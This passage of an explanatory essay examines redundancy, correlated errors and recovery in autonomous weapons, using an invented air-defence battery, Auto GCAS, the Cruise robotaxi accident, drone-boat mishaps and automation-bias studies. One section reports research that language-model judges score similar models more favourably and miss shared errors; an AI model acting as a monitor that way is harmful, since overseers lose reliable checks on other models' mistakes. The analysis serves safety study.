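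For the battery, suppose 90 per cent of friendly aircraft are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 10 per cent are hard, with θ = 0.091. The average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01, so each classifier is still wrong 1 time in 100. But the chance that both are wrong is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² = 0.00083, or 8.3 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent.

This happens because an error is evidence that the aircraft is a hard one. Before either classifier responds, an aircraft has a 10 per cent chance of being hard. If the first classifier gets it wrong, that chance rises to 91 per cent, because nearly all errors occur on hard aircraft. The second classifier is then wrong about 8 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent.

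The two programs here share no code, hardware or programmers, so an engineer who inspected the battery for common components might set β at zero. But the joint failure rate corresponds to a β of about 0.07.

A majority vote can increase errors on the hardest inputs. If 60 per cent of programs get a particular input wrong, a single program chosen at random has a 60 per cent chance of error on it, but a majority vote of three is wrong 65 per cent of the time, and a vote of nine 73 per cent. Adding more classifiers to the battery would therefore help an enemy who has found a decoy that fools most of them.

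### Forcing the channels to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every program comes from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if managers make the teams work differently, for example by assigning different programming languages or testing methods. This is *forced diversity*. Each method now has its own difficulties, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance of joint failure is

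E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two different programs can in theory do better than independent ones.

Suppose classifier A uses radar and struggles with one tenth of friendly aircraft, while classifier B uses infrared and struggles with a different tenth. As before, each has θ = 0.091 on its hard aircraft and 0.001 on the rest. The chance that both are wrong is about 0.2 in 10,000, a fifth of what it would be if their errors were independent. If half of the aircraft that are hard for A are also hard for B, the chance rises to about 4.2 in 10,000. Both figures are lower than the 8.3 in 10,000 for two classifiers of the same kind, but the second is higher than the 1 in 10,000 for independent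 errors.

Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends this argument from software to redundant hardware. In both cases, someone has to know that the difficulties differ. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They also warn that the more unusual method may be worse. If classifier B were wrong on 20 per cent of the aircraft that A gets wrong, and on many others, pairing A with a second copy of its own method could work better than pairing it with B.

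Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether software diversity is worthwhile. Airbus used it on the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams separate would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch errors in the requirements. That objection is serious for weapons, because if a specification treats every aircraft with a silent transponder as hostile, five programs written to it will all attack a friendly jet whose transponder has broken.

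Diversity is more useful when the system has something safe to do if its channels disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. A red signal delays a train, but an air-defense battery that holds fire whenever its classifiers disagree may let a missile through.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

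Cost used to limit N-version programming, since N programs cost roughly N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to try it again. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports one experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining different models gave less than half of the improvement expected if the models failed independently. In 1986, too, voting helped, but by less than independence would predict.

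The models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. In a separate set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

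Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. A buyer therefore can't assume that two highly accurate classifiers from rival firms will make different errors.

These percentages don't translate directly to the battery, because they show how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If the only labels are "hostile" and "friendly", two classifiers that are both wrong about an aircraft must give the same answer, so the benefit of redundancy depends on how often both are wrong about the same aircraft.

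Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that deals with this better. For questions with two possible answers, if one uses only each model's final answer, it reduces to an older measure called error consistency:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent classifiers that are each right 99 per cent of the time would agree on 98.02 per cent of aircraft. The pair in the Eckhardt and Lee example, where some aircraft are easy to classify and others hard, would agree on 98.17 per cent. That gives a similarity of about 0.07, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means identical answers. This pair is wrong together eight times as often as an independent pair, even though its similarity is close to 0, so a supplier should report the joint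 error rate as well.

Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. This may be partly because improvement removes the easy errors first and leaves the hard ones, an explanation Knight and Leveson considered for their programs. Shared training data probably contributes too.

This also affects plans to have one model check another, because a judge that shares a model's misconception will miss the resulting error. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others and found that the judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

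More recent studies found similar patterns in specialised work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models on medical questions. All three models agreed in many of the groups' high-risk errors, so a rule that referred only disagreements to a doctor would have missed those errors.

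Some apparent agreement on wrong answers comes from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. The paper describes such cases as exceptional, so they don't explain the general pattern, but a tester should check the answer key before concluding that the models share an error.

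Evidence also suggests that real differences in design help. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) combined the votes of three models for judging shopping searches. Two of them, built on different architectures, disagreed on 14.2 per cent of cases overall and on 26.8 per cent for one of the more abstract tasks. According to the paper, the vote could correct individual models because they made different errors.

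Adding models soon stops helping if their errors are correlated. According to a formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), if the correlation between any two models' results is 0.1, the average of 100 votes is about as steady as the average of nine independent ones. Adding more votes would never make the average steadier than that of ten independent ones.

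*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates how often a majority vote would still be wrong with unlimited voters. In its model, each voter's answer depends on a hidden score, and the scores are correlated. If every voter is right 99 per cent of the time and the correlation between scores is 0.5, adding voters cannot reduce the majority's error rate below about 5 in 10,000.

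Voting can still be useful despite these limits. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 language models on four tasks to estimate how their errors overlap. The resulting model could be used to predict losses on new items and to set how many votes to require when one kind of error is worse than the other. The battery's designers could do the same with planted tracks.

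### When safeguards cause accidents

Extra channels can also create new errors, because the voting program, cables and switches that connect them can fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow made a broader argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and *tightly coupled*. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways that nobody planned for or can easily see. Tight coupling means there is little slack between one event and the next, so a fault spreads before anyone can understand it.

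UNIDIR thinks autonomous weapons are likely to have both features, or to be part of larger systems that do. It also points out that complex systems have many connections through which one fault can affect several components, making it hard to tell which one has failed. A new safeguard usually adds more of these connections.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's argument against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one of his cases, the US Air Force worried that a Soviet attack might destroy the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland before it could send a warning, so it kept a B-52 bomber flying nearby whose crew could report whether the base was still there. In January 1968 a fire broke out on one of these bombers, which was carrying four hydrogen bombs, and it crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives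 in the bombs detonated, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been, American commanders might have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment and wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked, which was the mistake the bomber was supposed to prevent.

Sagan later argued that redundancy also changes how people behave. Two officers who check the same track may each assume the other is doing it carefully. Commanders who believe a weapon has three reliable safeguards may use it in more crowded skies than they would with one. Both effects could increase attacks on friendly aircraft even if the classifiers' error rates stayed the same.

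Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other *high-reliability theorists* reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, including air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. On a carrier, many people watch each landing from different positions, and even the most junior sailor on deck can stop flight operations. The researchers thought that constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to report mistakes could make up for much complexity, and they considered redundancy one of the main reasons these organisations were safe.

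Sagan chose nuclear weapons partly because their safety record seemed to support this view. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, but he found many close calls, and he found that organisations sometimes hid their mistakes or drew the wrong lessons from them. Neither side can easily prove its case, because a long record without a disaster might be due to good management or good luck, and Perrow's theory does not predict how many years should pass before the next accident.

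The carrier seems a poor model for the battery in one respect. Its crew handle thousands of landings and can learn from the small errors in them, whereas a battery may wait years for its first real attacker. The comparison is fairer for routine tracking of friendly aircraft, which happens every day. Carriers also have people in different places who can see different things, unlike three operators looking at one screen.

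### Choosing a second channel for the battery

The same mathematics applies when the channels are people. In the invented log, the battery's crew prevented 40 of 100 wrong attacks, but it stopped a much smaller share of those caused by friendly jets that looked like attackers than of those with other causes.

Suppose the commander can add either a second, equally good crew or an infrared check. The infrared check prevents 60 per cent of the wrong attacks on lookalike jets but no other errors. Working alone, it would prevent 30 of the 100 wrong attacks, while a second crew would prevent 40. The table assumes that, for each cause of error, the new checker's misses are unrelated to the first crew's.

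| Cause of the wrong hostile mark | Wrong marks | Attacks left by one crew | Attacks left by two crews | Attacks left by one crew and the infrared check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date list of safe corridors | 40 | 16 | 6.4 | 16 |
| Rule that treats a silent transponder as hostile | 10 | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Friendly jet that looks like an attacker | 50 | 40 | 32 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 | 36 |

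On its own, the infrared check is weaker than the second crew, but it adds more to the first crew's check because it catches more of what that crew misses. If the two crews' errors were fully independent, together they would miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the wrong attacks. They miss 40 per cent because both struggle with the same jets.

Even 40 is probably optimistic if the second crew sees the same screen and hears the first crew's opinion. A second crew in another building with a direct line to air traffic control might do much better with the out-of-date corridors, because it would have information the first crew lacked. A second classifier, even one from a different supplier, likewise needs a different sensor, training data or specification, and preferably more than one of these.

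The infrared check could also add less than expected. If its designers trained it on the same few types of aircraft as the radar classifier, both might fail on the same new allied jet. The only way to find out is to apply Knight and Leveson's method by giving both channels the same tracks and counting how often they are wrong together.

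## Testing whether the weapon can recover in time

In the invented log, the battery's crew noticed 60 of the 100 wrong hostile marks but repaired only 40. In the 20 cases the crew noticed but did not repair, the battery attacked a friendly aircraft. A second crew or an infrared check would have saved those aircraft only if it had noticed the errors sooner. To repair an error, the crew needs a safe state to put the weapon in and enough time to do so.

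### Which weapons have a safe state

A *loitering munition* is a drone that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it. If it dives from 600 metres at 60 metres a second and needs the last 100 metres to pull out, the operator has about eight seconds, minus any radio delay, to see that the target is a bus rather than a tank and call off the attack. After that, the munition might still be able to disarm its warhead and hit the bus without exploding.

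A rifle bullet covers 400 metres in roughly half a second and nobody can recall it, so any error has to be corrected before the shot. Many other weapons allow more time for recovery.

| Weapon | Possible safe state | What can rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition | Break off the dive, disarm, or crash on empty ground | Too little height, or no radio link |
| Guided missile with a radio link | Turn away or explode early | Too little time, jamming, or people below |
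| Guided missile without a link | Only what its own software can trigger | The software doesn't detect the error |
| Bullet or unguided shell, once fired | Usually none | – |
| Air-defence battery that has not fired | Hold fire | The track may be a real attacker |

If the crew doubts a track's label but can't tell whether the track is a friendly jet or a missile, neither firing nor holding fire is safe in both cases. Restarting the computer carries a similar risk. It would have corrected the Patriot's clock at Dhahran, but a missile could have arrived before the restart finished.

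### How many seconds the crew has

Suppose the battery stands on a coast with its radar 15 metres above the sea. The curve of the Earth hides a missile flying 5 metres above the waves until it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile takes 83 seconds to arrive. At 850 metres a second, it takes 29 seconds.

The crew can't use all of that time. The software needs several seconds to track and classify the object, and the interceptor needs time to reach it. If the interceptor has to hit the missile at a distance *d* from the battery, then

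time to decide = (*D* − *d*) ÷ *v* − *t* − *d* ÷ *u*

where *D* is the distance at which the radar first sees the missile, *v* is the missile's speed, *t* is the time for tracking and classifying, and *u* is the interceptor's average speed. The table uses illustrative values of 5 kilometres for *d*, 8 seconds for *t* and 500 metres a second for *u*.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
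| Time until it reaches the battery | 83.3 s | 29.4 s |
| Time until it is 5 km away | 66.7 s | 23.5 s |
| After subtracting tracking and classifying | 58.7 s | 15.5 s |
| After subtracting the interceptor's flight | 48.7 s | 5.5 s |

In 49 seconds, an operator can read the track's height and speed, call the aircraft by radio and wait for a reply. They might also reach air traffic control if the line is already open. In 5.5 seconds, an operator who is already watching the right track can press a button to stop the shot, but has no time to find out whether they should. This operator is close to the person Horowitz and Scharre imagined, who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

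Having more time doesn't guarantee a better decision. The crew of the *Vincennes* had several minutes and still misread the airliner's altitude. Against the slower missile, a crew that spends all 49 seconds on the first decision also gives up the chance of a second shot. If the battery instead fires as soon as it has classified the missile, the interceptor arrives after about 36 seconds, and if it misses, the crew has another 20 seconds to decide whether to fire again.

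A person can also make some of the decision in advance. At the start of a shift, for example, the commander could allow automatic fire only at objects that come in from the sea, below 50 metres and faster than 600 metres a second. Very few friendly aircraft fly like that. Airliners and most friendly jets fly at 300 metres a second or less, so the crew would have the most time to check the tracks they are most likely to misidentify. This depends on the software measuring height and speed correctly, since a friendly jet wrongly measured as meeting those conditions would get no human check.

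### How the F-16 avoids hitting the ground

A fighter pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness as blood drains from the brain. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, or eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. He was less than four seconds from a fatal crash when the jet rolled upright and climbed by itself.

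The software that saved him is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, who might be unconscious or might respond wrongly because he was disoriented. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) reports that despite these warnings and better training, the rate at which American military fighters flew into the ground had shown no statistically significant change in 40 years.

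Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the jet would follow if it started a recovery, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path is about to come within a safety margin of the ground, the system takes control. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or less if the jet is flying too slowly for that, until the jet is clear of the terrain. It then returns control to the pilot.

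The designers ranked three rules for the system, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose, and a system that kept taking over the controls would stop them from doing their job. Pilots can also switch the system off, and it can't prevent collisions when it is off.

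To find out how long the system had to wait before taking over, test pilots in 1997 flew towards the ground and triggered the same recovery themselves, at lower and lower heights, as long as they felt comfortable. They rated their anxiety each time. Engineers used these ratings to set the limit at 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the recovery would still work, because pilots would regard an earlier takeover as a nuisance.

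Suppose a jet is losing 200 metres of height a second and needs 700 metres to roll level and pull out (these figures are invented). At 1,000 metres above the ground, it has 300 metres, or 1.5 seconds, to spare. The system can take over only below 1,000 metres, and it must do so before the jet reaches 700 metres. A pilot who is awake and intends to pull out will nearly always have done so by then, so if the jet is still diving, that is good evidence that something is wrong.

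For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. It also helped that the system flew a manoeuvre they would have flown themselves and that two arrows on the display moved together as a takeover approached. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots could come to trust the system too much. Pilots who expect it to save them might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

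According to Airman Magazine, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. By the manufacturer's most recent count, reported in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, it has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. (The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because the page is older.) Like the stories of Petrov and other rescuers, these counts of saves leave out the failures, so they don't give a value for *r*. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 flights into terrain. Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design goal based on past accidents, which is weaker evidence than a rate measured in service.

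### Why few weapons can copy it

Auto GCAS works so well partly because its problem is unusually clear. Nobody disputes that flying into a hillside is an error. In a fighter, one manoeuvre nearly always prevents the crash, and engineers can calculate in advance how the jet will respond. The hill doesn't move and isn't disguised. If the system takes over by mistake, the pilot usually loses only a few seconds and some height.

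The battery has none of these advantages when it marks a jet as hostile. It can't use physics to calculate whether the jet is friendly, and wrongly holding fire can do far more harm than a delay of a few seconds.

Other aircraft may need a different recovery. Suplisson notes that a tanker or transport plane climbs too slowly to pull up over a mountain at the last second and may have to go around it instead. The 1.5 seconds applies to the F-16, and she adds that nobody had measured how early a takeover could come before tanker and transport pilots would find it a nuisance.

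A recovery system can also fail from the same cause as the thing it protects, which is called a common-cause failure. An F-16V of Taiwan's air force crashed into the sea in January 2026, and many people asked why the fleet did not yet have Auto GCAS. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor, Huang Yang-te, replied that the system relies on data from the jet's mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that the air force has said a computer failure could have caused the crash. If it did, Auto GCAS might have made no difference. A battery whose "hold fire" command runs through the same computer as its classifier could have the same problem.

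### The Cruise robotaxi accident

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The taxi then pulled over out of traffic, the programmed recovery for that kind of collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

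Pulling over is usually sensible, since other drivers may crash into a car stopped in a traffic lane. The software had detected that something was wrong, and the car was already standing still, which was the right safe state. It drove off again because the software had misjudged the type of accident. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

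Cruise changed the software of 950 cars so that they would stay put after a similar collision. The change fixed an error in the specification that no one knew about until someone was hurt.

Recent research on robots also treats finding the cause as a separate step between detection and recovery. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin discuss robots that sort radioactive waste inside sealed boxes. If a robot's arm drifts out of position because of slight noise in a motor, the robot can correct itself at once, but that correction won't work if the motor has failed, and someone has to repair or replace the robot. A robot that grips something sharp may tear its protective sleeve, and letting go won't undo the damage.

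*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned software, gives the simpler example of a robot that closes its gripper but fails to secure a cup. The cup may have moved, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the command may have come too late. Trying again at the same spot helps in only some of these cases. A failed attempt can also leave the robot in a position from which its original plan no longer works. The survey still lists recovery among the fundamental challenges for such robots.

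A weapon's wrong recovery could be as bad as the original error. Suppose a loitering munition detects that its target is a bus and diverts to a field that its map shows as empty, but displaced families have since put up tents there. A tester who counts only how often the munition breaks off its attack would score this as a success. Testers therefore need to count harmful recoveries separately, just as they needed to count the crew's misreadings of correct marks.

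### Weapons that lose their radio link

Many recoveries depend on a person sending a command, which an enemy can block by jamming the radio. Designers have to decide beforehand what the weapon does then. It can circle and wait, fly home, disarm and crash, or carry on with the attack. (US policy tells designers to make weapons end an engagement or ask the operator when they can't keep within the limits set for it.)

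An enemy who knows how a weapon responds to losing its link can exploit that response. If the weapon aborts its attack whenever it loses the link, the enemy can stop it by jamming, so armies facing heavy jamming have a strong reason to build weapons that continue. The operator of such a weapon can't correct any error that appears after the jamming starts.

Two reports from Ukraine in 2026 suggest that this is happening, though the evidence for both is thin. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a claim, reported on 10 June, that ten Ukrainian drones lost their communications link, then used onboard software to find and attack targets, killing Russian soldiers. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who may have an interest in making such drones sound capable. Nobody appears to have published recordings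 showing what the drones attacked or mistook for a target.

The second report concerns a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July. Its wreckage contained cameras and an Nvidia computer chip but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The missing antenna is decent evidence that nobody could have called off the attack by radio, but weaker evidence that software chose the victims. The drone might have used its cameras to navigate to a point a person had selected, and some drones in this war receive commands through an optical fibre instead of by radio. It is also unclear whether the civilians died because of an error or a deliberate attack.

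If the commanders are right, people could not intervene in either case once the link was lost, or if there had never been one. Any recovery then depended on the software, and neither report indicates how often the software would recognise a wrong target and turn away.

### Two accidents with drone boats

A person can also lose control with no enemy present. During a US Navy test, a support boat was towing a drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain. *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a Reuters report published by TRT World, quotes several people familiar with the accident. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), which calls for legal limits on such weapons, apparently describes the same event and says the drone had been out of human control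 for only three minutes.

Three minutes is a long time compared with the seconds the battery's crew has. The safe state was also simple, since the drone boat only had to stop its engine. One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error were both to blame, including breakdowns in communication between the boat's own systems and the separate software that controlled it. If the stop command depends on the connection that has failed, people nearby can know exactly what is wrong and still be unable to stop the boat. An independent engine cut-off would help, provided someone had tested it while the main software was commanding the engine to run.

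In another Navy test, off California, a drone boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat smashed into its side and vaulted over the deck. A stationary boat is safe only if the boats around it can detect and avoid it. Testers of weapons that operate in groups should therefore check what the others do when one stops.

### Handing control to a person

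A person who is handed control of a weapon needs time to notice the handover, understand the situation and act. Designers often treat the handover itself as a safe state, but if a battery alerts its operator 5 seconds before the last chance to stop a shot, the handover has not made it safe. The operator may also be out of practice, since people who mostly watch a machine can lose their skill at doing its job.

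Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, collected 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 standards, reports and papers. They sorted them into six categories, which then fitted 412 of another 448 requirements. In one example, a robot that fails enters a safe mode, alerts a person, or does both. In another, a person authorises the restart after a failure. If the battery's software holds fire before alerting the crew, a friendly jet survives while they work out what is wrong, but if it only alerts them, the countdown to the shot continues.

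A person who takes over during an automatic recovery can also ruin it. Early in the development of Auto GCAS, engineers let pilots override it at any time. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* reports that even a slight push the wrong way on the controls could send the jet below its minimum height, and that this changed the engineers' view of a constant override. Pilots still wanted the final say. The requirements listed in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) include letting the pilot intervene, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says the system has an override.

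Both risks are real, so whether to allow an override depends on whether the person or the software is more likely to be wrong in those seconds. A disoriented pilot near the ground is usually a worse judge than the software, but a battery operator who can see a transponder reply that the classifier ignored is probably a better one.

The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* argues that armed forces should build weapons that normally run without a person so that commanders can step back in. It expects people to hesitate, because fielding a machine for its superior judgement gives soldiers a reason to doubt their own. It also wants people to answer for overrides that turn out badly, unless the decision was justified at the time. That exception is essential because an officer who risks punishment for stopping a correct attack, but not for allowing a wrong one, has a career incentive not to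 intervene.

### Measuring recovery on the battery

Fault injection can measure recovery as well as detection. The tester plants a wrong mark, then records when the crew or software notices it and whether the battery reaches the safe state before the point of no return. The tester should repeat this with the main computer frozen, the radio jammed and an operator pushing the wrong button halfway through.

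Testers should break down the results by how much time was left. Here is how the crew's 60 detected errors might divide, again with invented numbers.

| Time left when the crew noticed | Errors noticed | Errors repaired in time | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 40 seconds | 24 | 23 | 0.96 |
| 20 to 40 seconds | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |
| Less than 20 seconds | 16 | 3 | 0.19 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |

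If the battery showed the crew every track 20 seconds earlier, and they noticed only the same errors as before, each error would move up a row. If the crew then repaired the same share of errors in each row as before, they would repair about 53 errors instead of 40, and attacks on friendly aircraft would fall from 60 to 47.

Raising the radar is one way to gain time against low-flying objects. At 60 metres above the sea instead of 15, it would first detect the missile in the earlier example at about 41 kilometres instead of 25. Against the missile flying at 850 metres a second, the crew would have 24 seconds to decide instead of 5.5.

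## Testing the person who is meant to catch the machine's errors

Raising the battery's radar gives the crew more seconds, which helps only if they use them to check the software's mark rather than just prepare to act on it. The crew in the invented log prevented 40 of 100 wrong attacks during ordinary shifts. After a year of watching software that marks 99 of every 100 friendly tracks correctly, the same people might do much worse, because supervising a machine is a different task from doing its job.

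### What supervision does to attention and skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, and then ask a person to make sure the machine does it properly. They also leave that person the parts of the task they didn't know how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. If the computer uses more data than a person can handle, or works faster, the person can't follow its decisions and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

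Operators who rarely do a task by hand get worse at it, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely have to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

Recent evidence of this loss of skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had started using software to point out growths during bowel examinations. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they examined without it afterwards. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so this isn't proof that the doctors lost skill. If they did, it happened within a few months of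 starting to use the software.

Attention declines much faster than skill. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

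People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 picture in 100 did. The battery gets about 1 friendly track in 100 wrong, so for an operator who examined every track, errors would be roughly as rare as the tools were when Wolfe's subjects did worst.

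People miss more of a machine's errors when its reliability is constant. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) gave people several simulated flying tasks at once while software monitored the engine gauges for them. When the software's reliability never changed, people caught 33 per cent of its failures. When it alternated between high and low, they caught 82 per cent. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, which suggests that the others could see them but had stopped looking.

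### Two kinds of automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking. It leads to *omission errors*, where the person misses something because the machine gave no warning, and *commission errors*, where the person follows wrong advice from the machine. At the battery, an operator makes an omission error by overlooking a missile that the software failed to mark, and a commission error by approving an attack on a friendly jet because the software marked it hostile.

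Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They asked 80 students to keep a simulated aircraft on course while watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were always right, and told the students with the aid that it was very reliable but not perfect.

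On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students who had the aid missed 41 per cent of these events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. On another six occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 65 per cent of the time. The aid improved performance when it worked properly.

In the battery's terms, these students caught 35 per cent of the wrong recommendations, even though correct information was on the same screen. So giving reviewers good evidence doesn't guarantee that they will look at it.

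Professionals make the same errors as students at a simulator, who have little at stake. In a test by Mosier and colleagues (1998), commercial pilots missed about 55 per cent of the events that the automation failed to announce. They also shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire message, and about two thirds of them later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. The crew of the *Vincennes* likewise reported a descent that their instruments did not show.

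Experienced people are somewhat less likely to accept a machine's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists | AI's rating was right | AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
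| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If a commander tested reviewers only on cases the AI got right, all three groups would look equally good, because they differ only when the AI is wrong. Those are also the cases where the commander needs the reviewer.

### Experiments on identifying enemies

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested.

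In a survey of ordinary citizens, people who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to defer to it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more likely to defer too much, if it moves them from ignorance to slight familiarity. But the respondents weren't facing a real attack, and the survey compared people with different levels of knowledge, so it doesn't show how a course would change one person's behaviour.

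In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed people a rapid series of images and asked them to decide whether one marked target was an enemy or a civilian, and whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, more often than the robot's, but deferring to it lowered their accuracy to about 50 per cent.

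People sometimes make the opposite error and reject advice from a machine that is more accurate than they are, often after seeing it make a mistake. Researchers call this *algorithm aversion*. An operator with this tendency would block correct engagements.

Chatbots seem to produce deference too. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School call one version of it "cognitive surrender". Defense One (2026) reports that they found people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong.

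### Whether people and machines do better together

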